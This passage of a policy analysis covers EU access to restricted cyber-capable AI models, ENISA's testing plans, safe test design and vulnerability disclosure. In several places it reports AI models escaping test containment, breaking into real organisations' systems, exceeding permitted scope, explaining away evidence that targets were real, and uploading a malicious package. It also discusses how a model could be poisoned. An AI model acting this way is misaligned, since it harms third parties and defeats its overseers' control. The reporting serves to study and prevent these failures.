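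**Secure handling on the EU side.** Anthropic requires every Glasswing partner to meet security requirements before receiving the model, and the June talks concerned a framework for "secure access" at ENISA. In programmes like this, the weights normally stay on the provider's servers and users log in from outside, so the main risks are stolen login details and stolen results. A list of unrepaired flaws in European government software would be almost as valuable to a spy as the model itself. Secure handling must also keep the model contained. The day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured evaluation and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

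heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* relays a Financial Times report that the two sides were negotiating over how much the provider could see of EU systems. To find flaws in a program, a model has to read its code, and to assess a network, it needs to know which machines are connected and how they are configured. All of this information passes through the provider's computers. The provider has good reason to keep records, because it can detect misuse only by looking at what users ask. ENISA would want the provider to keep few records and delete them soon, since a US company could have to hand them to US authorities. Possible compromises include automatic screening without human readers, a fixed date for deletion, and a rule that ENISA submits only code that is already public. Limiting submissions to public code would protect secrets best but would exclude the systems that most need checking.

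Techzine reports that ENISA's access is limited to defensive use. This clearly rules out breaking into someone else's network, but much defensive work resembles an attack. Defenders often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, because manufacturers receive many reports of flaws that turn out to be harmless. The same exploit would work against any organisation that has not installed the patch. A usable rule therefore has to specify whose systems the user may test, with whose permission, and what happens to the exploit afterwards.

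ENISA received Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 already existed. According to an insider cited by Techzine, the British institute, one of the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos, did not get 5.1 either, so Anthropic was not singling out the EU. The model's usefulness to defenders also depends on its safeguards, because a provider can supply the same version with strict or loose ones. With strict safeguards, the model may refuse to write an exploit that a defender needs. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards apply to ENISA's copy, and any results from its tests will be hard to interpret without that information.

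### The American government's influence on access

An agreement between ENISA and a provider does not bind the US government. In June the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the review may take up to 30 days and concentrates on advanced cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns. The order states that it creates no compulsory licence, but the firm cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of users.

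The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 made the framework seem less voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that the suspension turned it into a licensing system in practice. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the suspension left some foreign governments doubting whether they could depend on the United States. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments among the unknowns. That may be the most important term for ENISA, which cannot negotiate it with Anthropic.

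American lawyers have questioned the legal basis of the June order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog concludes that neither export-control law nor sanctions law squarely supports it. One difficulty is that in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created an export category covering model weights. These legal doubts are of little help to European users, because Anthropic complied at once and the suspension ended after 18 days, long before a court would normally have decided a case.

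### The Access Blueprint

The Commission's response is Key Action 2 of the July 2026 Action Plan, a "European Blueprint for structured access to advanced AI capabilities for cybersecurity purposes". The Record considers it the plan's most significant measure. The Commission is due to publish the blueprint by the end of 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early December, so the Action Plan's description remains the best guide to its contents.

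The European Commission accepts that safety may justify restricted access, but complains that providers often do not explain which organisations they admit or how they choose them. The Blueprint is meant to supply the missing criteria for five kinds of applicant: EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. It should also describe how to identify these applicants. A hospital and a university laboratory would presumably have to show different things, since the hospital needs to protect its own systems and the laboratory wants to study the model.

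The Commission also wants security conditions, so that giving European users access does not create undue risk, and a mechanism that simplifies access for those who qualify. Providers would use the same mechanism to tell the EU early about planned access programmes. Organisations that already have access to a model would share what they learn about it. In the Mythos case, early notice could have let ENISA prepare its secure arrangements before April, instead of starting after the offer.

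Where Europe needs timely access to a frontier model for general use, the Commission and the Member States will explore funding it together, including through joint procurement. A single large buyer can negotiate conditions that a municipal water company cannot, such as limits on the records the provider keeps. The Commission also wants the Blueprint to set out what the EU will do if a provider or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws a model. The Commission does not specify these measures, but they could include an agreed replacement model, a period in which users can retrieve their results, or a common approach to the foreign government.

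The Blueprint will be guidance and create no new obligations for providers. A company could agree with every criterion and still refuse an applicant. Its main legal connection is to the Code of Practice, which mentions staged access as an example of a safeguard against systemic risk. A provider that follows the Blueprint could cite it in its Model Report as evidence that it chose its users carefully, which gives companies some reason to adopt it. The Blueprint offers no such benefit to a provider that would rather not give any Europeans access, and it cannot override a US government order.

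### A grid operator applies

Suppose a Belgian electricity grid operator with 1,500 staff wants to use a Mythos-class model to check the software that controls its substations. Its only experience with AI is with office assistants. The table applies the elements the Commission has announced to this case. The details are assumptions that can only be checked against the final text.

| Element | What the operator could show | What could hold up the application |
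|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | It is a large organisation in the energy sector, so NIS2 covers it and the national authority can confirm its identity | The Blueprint may rank applicants, and a national transmission company could come first |
| Purpose | It will examine its own control software, in a copy that is not connected to the grid | The manufacturer owns the code, and the licence may forbid outsiders to analyse it |
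| Security | Six named engineers, multi-factor authentication, a separate room and network, and complete logs | Former contractors still have accounts on the network where the operator planned to store the results |
| Handling of flaws | It will report them privately to the manufacturer and delete exploits after the repair | It can install patches in substations only twice a year |
| Early notice | It can clean up its accounts and obtain the manufacturer's consent before the model appears | The provider tells nobody in Europe about the programme until launch |
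| Joint procurement | It will buy through a common contract with other operators | The Commission has promised only to explore this |
| Withdrawn access | It exports its results every day and keeps a weaker open-weight model on its own computers | Its engineers have stopped practising the work without the model |

The operator is clearly the kind of organisation the Commission has in mind, but it should not get access on the day it applies. The old accounts are a serious weakness, because anyone who took one over could read the list of flaws in the substations. The operator can fix this in a week or two. The manufacturer's consent will probably take longer, and the operator may do better to ask the manufacturer to run the search, since the manufacturer has the source code and can fix what it finds for every customer.

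If the operator goes ahead, a sensible approval would last six months, cover only the disconnected copy, and let the provider keep only the data it needs to detect misuse. The model should have no route to the live grid, where an agent that misunderstands its task could cut off power to a town rather than just waste an afternoon of testing.

The operator could also skip the Blueprint and apply directly to the provider, as some European organisations evidently did in the spring. The provider would then make its own selection, and an operator it rejected would have no obvious way to find out why. The Blueprint would help the operator mainly by providing a common form that several providers accept and a national authority that can vouch for the operator.

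### Restricting access or widening it

Restricting a capable model to defenders gives them time to find and repair flaws before attackers can find them. The repairs protect far more people than the model's users. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux, a Spanish hospital can protect itself by installing the update, without needing access to Mythos. This is a strong argument for first admitting the makers of widely used software, most of whom are American.

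Each additional user gives attackers another account to target. If, for illustration, each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of having an account taken over, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A provider may notice and close a stolen account before much harm is done, but because the risk grows with each organisation, it may still want to limit the total number, even when applicants are trustworthy.

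Repairs to common software do not protect every product, however. Nobody in Glasswing has much reason to check a tax system written for one Member State or a controller that a small European manufacturer sells to 40 water companies. Attackers may turn to such products as the well-known ones improve. To check them, European defenders need either the model or someone who will use it on their behalf. GMF cites a fall of roughly 47% in average repair times in 2025, as AI-driven scanning became widespread, and stresses that defenders gain only if their access is reliable. The figure suggests that ordinary organisations can use such tools, although it does not prove that scanning caused the improvement.

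OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, says that advanced models can give defenders an advantage during a short "defender's window" and urges governments to help defenders get them. OpenAI sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The document also reports that, during internal tests, OpenAI's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anyone who receives a model with reduced safeguards, such as a grid operator, could also lose control of it.

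How long the window stays open depends largely on how quickly open-weight models, which attackers can run without anyone's permission, catch up with the frontier. In June, Barczentewicz's *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* estimated that GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was five to six months behind Mythos and Fable, based on benchmarks and his own experience with coding tasks. ENISA's July paper estimated that open-weight models would take nine to twelve months to catch up with the frontier of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

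ENISA's figure is a forecast, while Epoch AI's measures a gap that already existed. A gap in test scores may also understate the difference in real work, because some developers prepare their models for well-known tests. But the estimates are close enough to show how much a delay shortens the time defenders have. Selected partners received Mythos 5 in June. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, they will match it in December 2026 or January 2027. An organisation that started in June would then have six to seven months to work, while one that started in September, as ENISA apparently did, would have three to four. On ENISA's longer estimate, it would have seven to ten.

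The grid operator has even less time. If its application takes three months, as ENISA's did after the offer, and it has two maintenance periods a year, a flaw found at a random time would wait another three months on average for its patch. By the end of those six months, according to Epoch AI's estimate, attackers would have an open-weight model about as good as the one the operator used. Faster approval would help, but so would a third maintenance period, which doesn't require the AI company's permission.

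The short gap makes long restrictions harder to justify and quick access for defenders more important. A provider that restricts a model for a year gains little from the last six months if a comparable one is already free to download. The first months are useful only if the people who can repair important software spend them doing so. This favours a brief restricted period in which the provider admits software manufacturers at once and infrastructure operators soon after. Applicants would complete the necessary checks in advance. The Blueprint could support that order if the Commission treats speed as one of its criteria.

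Defenders can also use other models while they wait for access. At the May hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already fixing their own flaws successfully with less sophisticated models, and rejected talk of a "doomsday". The Commission likewise encourages organisations to start with available models, particularly open-source ones. An operator that has never scanned its software will probably find many flaws with a model from last year.

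### European models as an alternative

The Commission's longer-term answer is for Europe to build its own frontier models. It argues that without computing power, models and data, Europe will remain a vulnerable user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". It published this argument less than a month after the June suspension. Building the models would take hundreds of billions of euros, but the Commission says that not building them may cost even more, and that this cost will grow each year as the gap widens. It gives no calculation for this claim, which depends on how often others would cut Europe off and for how long.

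The Commission has already awarded time on EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputers, to a consortium called EUROPA, which is to build an advanced open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission is also funding a network of research laboratories and preparing a joint initiative with France and Germany. In June it began consulting on a new European fund that would buy shares in strategic technology companies and attract private investors. Some companies are making their own arrangements. The French bank BNP Paribas has expanded its partnership with Mistral AI in Paris to prepare for powerful cyber models, heise online reports.

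None of this will replace Mythos in time for the present window. At the end of November, an EU envoy quoted in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) gave Europe until roughly the end of 2027 or the middle of 2028 to catch up. On every estimate above, open-weight models will have matched the restricted models of mid-2026 long before then. European models could help with later generations, and they would protect users against a foreign order to switch a model off.

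If a European model were open source, no foreign government could withdraw it from a hospital that had downloaded it, but the EU would also be unable to withdraw it from criminals. If the model were as good at hacking as the restricted American models, its developers would face the same choice as Anthropic about whether to restrict it. Restricting it would mean giving up the openness that the Commission is funding.

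Barczentewicz instead recommends that Europe use smaller models for routine work and build enough data centres that American companies come to rely on them to serve their own customers. If the US government then cut Europe off, it would hurt Americans as well. This would require faster building permits and grid connections, but perhaps no subsidies. In the July debate on the Action Plan, Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe's dependency lay mainly in infrastructure, not models.

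He also criticises the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission has proposed to reduce foreign control over the cloud and AI services that public authorities buy. The proposal sorts these services into four levels of assurance, and by his reading the strictest level would in effect exclude American-owned providers. Authorities working on defence and intelligence would be protected from a sudden order from Washington, but they would lack the most capable models from the start.

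## Testing models in a secure environment

A hospital or grid operator that obtains a capable model does not yet know whether it will do defensive work well or safely. The provider's Model Report is little help because it covers the harm the model could cause in the EU. The European Commission's Action Plan therefore separates compliance evaluation from operational testing.

### Compliance evaluation and operational testing

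| | Compliance evaluation | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What risks does the model pose, and do the provider's safeguards work? | How well does the model perform a particular security task? |
| Who runs the test | The provider and outside evaluators, from 2027 perhaps including the planned EU evaluation capacity | The public authority or company that may use the model |
| Who uses the result | The provider, in its risk assessment, and the AI Office | The organisation that ran the test, and ENISA when it writes guidance |
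| Likely effect of a bad result | More safeguards, a restricted release or action by the Commission | The organisation does not use the model for that task |

A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a provider trains a model to refuse to write exploits and adds filters that stop nearly every attempt to get round the refusals. Evaluators conclude that the risk of misuse is acceptable. A hospital then gives the model 200 suspected flaws in its patient-records software and asks which ones an attacker could use. Answering reliably would often require writing an exploit, so the safeguards lead the model to decline 150 times and guess at the rest, which makes it useless for this job.

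If the provider removed the safeguards for all its customers, the results could be reversed. Loosening them only for vetted defenders might satisfy both the evaluators and the hospital. A model can also fail an operational test for more ordinary reasons, such as having little information about the fifteen-year-old software on an X-ray machine.

### The platform that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are building

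Key Action 3 gives ENISA and the Joint Research Centre until the end of 2026 to develop a secure platform for operational tests. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists finance, energy, health, transport and public administration among the sectors the platform should help. The Centre may upgrade a platform it already runs rather than build a new one.

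Participants will bring their own tools and access keys, the codes a provider uses to identify a customer. They will pay their own costs and be responsible for their own test methods, under shared rules on security and confidentiality. ENISA, in coordination with the Centre, should decide who may use the platform and should pool the results.

The platform will therefore not give anyone access to a model. A hospital will not be able to test Mythos there unless Anthropic has given the hospital access. Cost may be less of an obstacle than access. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so twenty runs would cost about $3,400, probably less than the wages of the engineers who prepare the runs and check the results.

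Letting participants choose their methods makes the results harder to pool. If one hospital counts every flaw the model reports and another counts only those an engineer has confirmed, adding their totals is meaningless. After the AI Office and foreign safety institutes tested AI agents together, the European Commission noted that "small changes in evaluation design can significantly impact results". ENISA could set a few common tasks and definitions, but the Action Plan does not require this.

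To test models on realistic networks, the European Commission wants to adapt existing cyber ranges and build new ones only in sectors that have none. Companies can offer their own ranges and may receive pooled results in return. Reusing ranges avoids the slow work of building another one like Zero Energy. However, a range built to train people may contain old flaws with published solutions. If those solutions were in a model's training data, the test would overstate the model's ability.

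The platform does not appear to be running yet. On 9 October, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as still under construction. By early December, neither ENISA nor the JRC seemed to have announced an opening or named any participants, although their deadline is the end of the month. Techzine reports ENISA's view that speed matters because frontier models keep advancing. Speed also matters for test results, since a result from the autumn may no longer hold for the version on sale in spring.

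### The tests of Chinese open-weight models

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre have started testing models without waiting for the platform. In October, three EU officials confirmed to Politico that both were examining Chinese open-weight models. According to Stanciuc, neither body had spoken about the work before.

The Centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. It is examining the models' capabilities, limitations and risks as part of a wider study that includes leading American and European models. Maciej Berestecki, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission did not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work. Another official said safety and security were not the main focus, so the study is not a compliance evaluation.

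Less is known about ENISA's tests. Its director, Juhan Lepassaar, said the agency was testing a couple of Chinese models, but the published account does not include the purpose of the tests or details of the computers running the models. ENISA was already testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it could at least compare open and restricted models on the same tasks.

Neither body has named the models or published results, so nobody can treat the tests as an endorsement or a warning. Companies are choosing models on their own. Politico reported the same week that a large German technology company had replaced Mistral's models with Chinese open ones.

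### What running a model locally does and does not solve

When a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, with no connection to outside networks, its code, network plans and test results stay inside the hospital. The model also stays the same until the hospital changes it, so test results from March still apply in June. With a hosted model, the provider may have changed the model or its filters by then.

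Moving the weights to Europe does not change what the model learned in training. If its developer or someone else poisoned it, the model might reliably find flaws in most programs but overlook them in one manufacturer's code. In a report strongly critical of China, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners concluded that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

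Models can behave differently depending on how the user asks, as their answers to political questions show. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers on subjects sensitive to Beijing from models that European companies offer. GLM, a Chinese model available through Mistral, refused or repeated propaganda in 64% of its answers in Chinese and 47% in English. A European model had a similar problem. Mistral's own Medium model denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of ten in French and English, so testing it only in French would have missed the problem.

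These figures come from one commentator's tests and depend on how he classified the answers. Slanted answers about history also do not prove that a model conceals flaws in software. But the results show that hosting a model in Europe does not remove behaviour it learned in training, and they are a good reason to test a security model in every language and type of code it will handle.

Running a model locally also removes the provider's filters and account monitoring, so an intruder who takes over the hospital's server could use the model to attack the rest of the network. Ofonagoro (2026) stresses in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that local use still requires testing, access controls and oversight. A sensible hospital would protect the server as carefully as the one that holds its administrators' passwords.

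### When a test reaches the real world

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. The test environment then has to contain the model, and in 2026 several environments failed to.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models being tested broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises on fictional networks built by Irregular. Anthropic told them that the network was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models came across real systems while searching and treated them as part of the exercise.

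Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The low rate is not very reassuring, because evaluators run a huge number of tests and nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened, including the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first review missed and which came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

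The models in the first three incidents reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. One recognised the signs and carried on. Another reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped on its own, but only after breaking in. Three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better, as Anthropic cautions.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both poor operational security and two faults in the models: explaining away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

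A case at the UK AI Security Institute supports the later explanation because the internet connection was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests.

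Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which models worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these actions had minimal impact, but it has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

### How to design a safe test

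After these incidents, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. A hospital or bank can adapt most of them.

The test network should have no route to the internet, except a single connection to the provider's servers if the model is hosted. The access key for a hosted model should stay on a separate machine outside the test environment. Before every test, testers should check the isolation by trying to reach outside addresses from each machine. Anthropic also recommends that testers first ask the model, under close supervision, to look for a way out and to stop and report if it finds one.

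The written instructions should also list the machines the model may attack, the actions it may take and the limits of the network. Anthropic advises writing "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access". If a setup error leaves the network connected to the internet, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat a real website as simulated. Testers should also make sure the task has a solution, because a model whose target is offline tends to look for another target. In one of the July incidents, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Testers can avoid this by using addresses that end in ".test", which nobody can register.

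Patient records and messages in the test should be synthetic, meaning invented. Removing names from real records is not enough, because a rare diagnosis and an admission date may still identify a patient. Synthetic records also limit what a hosted model's provider can see. Copies of real machines often contain forgotten passwords, which testers should replace with credentials that work only in the test and expire afterwards. Testers should also put a spending limit on the access key.

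Testers should log every prompt, command and network connection on a computer that the model cannot alter. A person or program must also check the log against the permitted scope during the test. In the July incidents, the transcripts existed, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had reviewed them thoroughly enough.

It should be possible to stop a test immediately, without calling a meeting. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A hospital could set its firewall to cut the connection after any attempt to reach an unlisted address, and give one person on duty the authority to end the test. In one of the July incidents, something a model had put online was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it in that time, so reading the logs the next morning would have been too late to prevent this.

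Finally, the testers need rules for unexpected flaws. A model may discover a real flaw in a commercial product that hundreds of other hospitals use. The testers should then stop exploring, do only what is needed to confirm the flaw, lock away any exploit and report it to a person named in advance, who informs the manufacturer privately. If the model reaches someone else's system, they should end the run, keep the logs and tell the owner at once.

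### A test plan for a hospital

Suppose a hospital with 2,000 staff wants to know whether an AI model would be better at finding flaws in its network than the scanning program it already owns. The figures in this example are invented.

The engineers copy part of the network onto 60 virtual machines, with synthetic patient records and simulated infusion pumps. They plant 40 flaws, ten of them serious, and keep the list on paper. They then test the old scanner, a hosted model and an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. Each tool gets three runs of eight hours, and the engineers restore the network after each run.

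Before the first run, the hospital decides to adopt a model only if the model finds at least eight of the serious flaws, requires no more than 80 hours of checking, and never interrupts a service or tries to leave the test network. If the engineers set these limits afterwards, they might adjust them to favor the tool they liked.

| Measure | Old scanner | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
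| Planted flaws found (of 40) | 18 | 32 | 26 |
| Serious flaws found (of 10) | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | 30 | 48 | 104 |
| Correct reports as a share of all reports | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Hours needed to check the reports | 36 | 60 | 98 |
| Median time from report to working repair | 9 days | 4 days | 6 days |
| Services interrupted in all three runs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attempts to leave the network in all three runs | 0 | 0 | 1 |

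The figures come from each tool's middle run, except in the last two rows. Checking a report takes 45 minutes on average, and the engineers have to check the false alarms too, because any of them might be a real flaw that nobody planted. The hosted model requires 24 more hours of checking than the scanner and finds 14 more flaws, which is less than two hours per extra flaw. The local model finds eight more flaws than the scanner, but each takes nearly eight extra hours of checking.

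Because the test included only 40 flaws, the hosted model's true success rate on flaws of this kind could be from about 65% to 90% at 95% confidence, and the local model's from about 50% to 78%. These ranges overlap, so the hospital cannot be sure that the hosted model is better than the local model. The hosted model's lead over the scanner, whose range is about 31% to 60%, is more convincing. The test also covers only flaws that the engineers thought of, and real attackers may use others.

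The repair times also need careful interpretation, because they run only until a repair works in the test network and exclude installation in the real hospital. If the staff can manage six repairs a week, the 32 flaws the hosted model found will take them more than five weeks, so a tool that found twice as many would mostly lengthen the queue.

Only the hosted model meets all the limits. But the test used synthetic records, and in daily work the hosted model would have access to information about the hospital's real network, as might its provider. The hospital could approve the hosted model for six months on machines that hold no patient data, keep using the scanner on the others, and test the local model again after confining it more tightly. It should also repeat the test whenever the provider changes the hosted model or its filters.

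### The attack tests that DORA requires

Large financial firms already have to undergo a much tougher test. DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Authorities also select some firms, mostly large or systemically important ones, for threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, skilled testers imitate the criminals or states most likely to attack the firm and try to break into its live systems.

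The firm proposes which critical functions to test, and the authority approves the choice. An outside company then studies who might attack those functions and how. The testers spend at least twelve weeks on the attack, and only a small group inside the firm knows about it. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack, the firm plans repairs, and the authority confirms that the test met the rules. The largest banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

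The ENISA platform tests how well a model performs in a simulated network, so it cannot replace DORA's attack tests, which measure how well a bank's staff and defences hold up in the bank's real network. The Commission mentions DORA in the Action Plan but does not connect the platform with these tests.

A bank could still use the platform to prepare. DORA does not forbid testers from using AI agents, and they may want to use one to imitate criminals who do. In a live payment system, an agent that goes beyond its scope could stop customers' payments. The testers should therefore first show on a cyber range that the agent stays within its scope and that they can stop it. Synthetic data and complete isolation are no longer possible on the live system, so restricted credentials, constant monitoring and the ability to stop the agent quickly matter even more there.

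AI models can also improve a lot in the three years between tests. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold in that time. A bank that did well in a test in early 2026 has learned little about how it would fare against an attacker using a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. The authorities can require a particular firm to test more often, and a bank can use its yearly tests to try AI-assisted attacks on a copy of its systems.

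If a bank uses a hosted AI service for a critical function, the attack test may have to cover that service too. The bank must make sure the provider takes part, and a provider with many financial customers can arrange one joint test for several of them. NIS2 requires hospitals to have procedures for judging whether their security measures work, but it does not require a simulated attack on their live systems.

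## Handling the vulnerabilities that AI finds

A test like the hospital's can reveal dozens of flaws in a day, many of them in software the hospital did not write and cannot repair. The usual next step is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and makes it public later. EU law gives manufacturers, national authorities and operators a role in this process, but the manufacturers' duty to fix flaws does not start until December 2027.

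### One flaw from discovery to installation

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a free software library that two volunteers maintain. A German manufacturer has built the library into a gateway that connects infusion pumps to hospital networks, and a Spanish hospital uses the gateway.

Someone first has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by writing an input that triggers it. No EU law requires the finder to do this, and a finder who skips it leaves the work to the recipient. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws to confirm. One organisation told ENISA that it had about 80 CVEs (entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the worldwide catalogue of publicly known flaws) in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began to use frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day.

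The finder then reports the flaw privately to the volunteers and, ideally, to the manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a disclosure policy and publish a contact address for such reports. Article 12 of NIS2 requires each Member State to name one of its CSIRTs as coordinator. If the finder or the manufacturer asks for help, the coordinator can identify the companies affected, pass on anonymous reports and negotiate a publication date. The coordinator is most useful when many manufacturers use the same library and all need a patch before the flaw becomes public. ENISA warns that it and the national CSIRTs may not have enough capacity to handle a large surge in reports.

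The recipients then triage the flaw, deciding how serious it is and how soon to deal with it. The manufacturer can do this only if it knows that the gateway contains the library, so the Act requires manufacturers to keep a machine-readable list of their products' main components.

The manufacturer must fix the flaw "without delay", in light of the risk, and normally supply the update free of charge. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days. The duty lasts for the product's support period, which is at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. The manufacturer must also tell the volunteers about the flaw and share any fix it has written. It must repair its gateway even if they never reply.

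These duties do not apply to older, unmodified products, so the Act will never require the manufacturer to patch a gateway that it sold in 2026 and left unchanged. But the manufacturer must already report flaws that attackers are exploiting, even in older products.

Once the patch is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the remedy. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the patch if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. According to Anthropic, those who find a flaw conventionally publish it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner.

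The hospital must then install the patch. Article 21 of NIS2 requires it to handle vulnerabilities as part of managing its cyber risks, but again sets no deadline in days. The Commission's more detailed rules for cloud providers and some other digital companies require them to patch within a "reasonable time". These companies can skip a patch that would do more harm than good if they record their reasons.

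eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank gave the large banks it supervises until 31 October to submit plans for AI-related cyber threats. The boards also had to assess whether their banks had the staff and budget to support faster patching.

### Where the flaws pile up

Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of this process, covering open-source flaws found by all its Claude models, including Mythos. The figures below come from its disclosure dashboard, as updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the percentages are calculated from them.

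| Stage | Findings | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | – |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
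| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Among the findings that people have reviewed, the models are rarely wrong about whether a flaw exists. But Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample, and the 94.2% figure may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. That figure also includes flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

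The models are less reliable about severity. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives figures from May for 1,752 findings rated high or critical before review. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 (62% of the 1,752) as high or critical.

By Anthropic's count in May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. Between 22 May and 2 November, they received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

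Many of those reports are recent, but that explains only part of the gap. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later, well past the customary 90 days. Maintainers may have decided not to fix some of them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found the tiny number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejected the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's dashboard partly addresses the criticism about withheld details. It lists a hash, a short code calculated from the details, for each of 7,349 findings. When Anthropic later publishes the details of a finding, anyone can recalculate the code to check whether the company has changed those details. Until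 then, outsiders cannot check that a listed flaw is real.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

The most widely quoted figure on how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities comes from Google's *M-Trends 2026*. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that first exploitation now comes a mean of seven days before the patch is released, compared with 63 days after it in 2018. CERT-EU does not explain which flaws Google counted or how it dated the first attacks.

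A mean of minus seven days cannot show that exploitation "typically" occurs before a patch exists, which is what CERT-EU concludes from it. The mean would be the same if attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean also falls when attackers use more zero-days, even if they take as long as before to exploit flaws that already have patches, and it leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. A hospital deciding how quickly to install patches would learn more from a separate figure for flaws first exploited after a patch is released.

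Other evidence suggests that attackers are getting faster. ENISA cites an industry estimate that they can develop an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw within 15 minutes, which is presumably close to the fastest case. In Anthropic's tests on a part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while the previous model produced two. CERT-EU puts the usual patching cycle in large organisations at 30 to 60 days. Even if attackers needed a week after a patch's release to develop an exploit, most of these organisations would still be exposed.

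### Why faster discovery can favour attackers

When a defender finds a flaw, the danger is that someone else will find it too before users have the patch. This used to be fairly unlikely for an obscure flaw that had taken an expert months to find. But if attackers and defenders run similar models on the same open-source code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. The Dutch cybersecurity centre, which ENISA cites, believes that autonomous agents remove the advantage defenders had from finding a flaw in private.

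AI also helps attackers work back from a published patch to the flaw it fixes, because it can quickly compare the old and new versions of a program. Attackers need to check far less than defenders do. They can discard a hundred failed exploits and use the one that works, while defenders have to confirm each finding and make sure the repair breaks nothing else.

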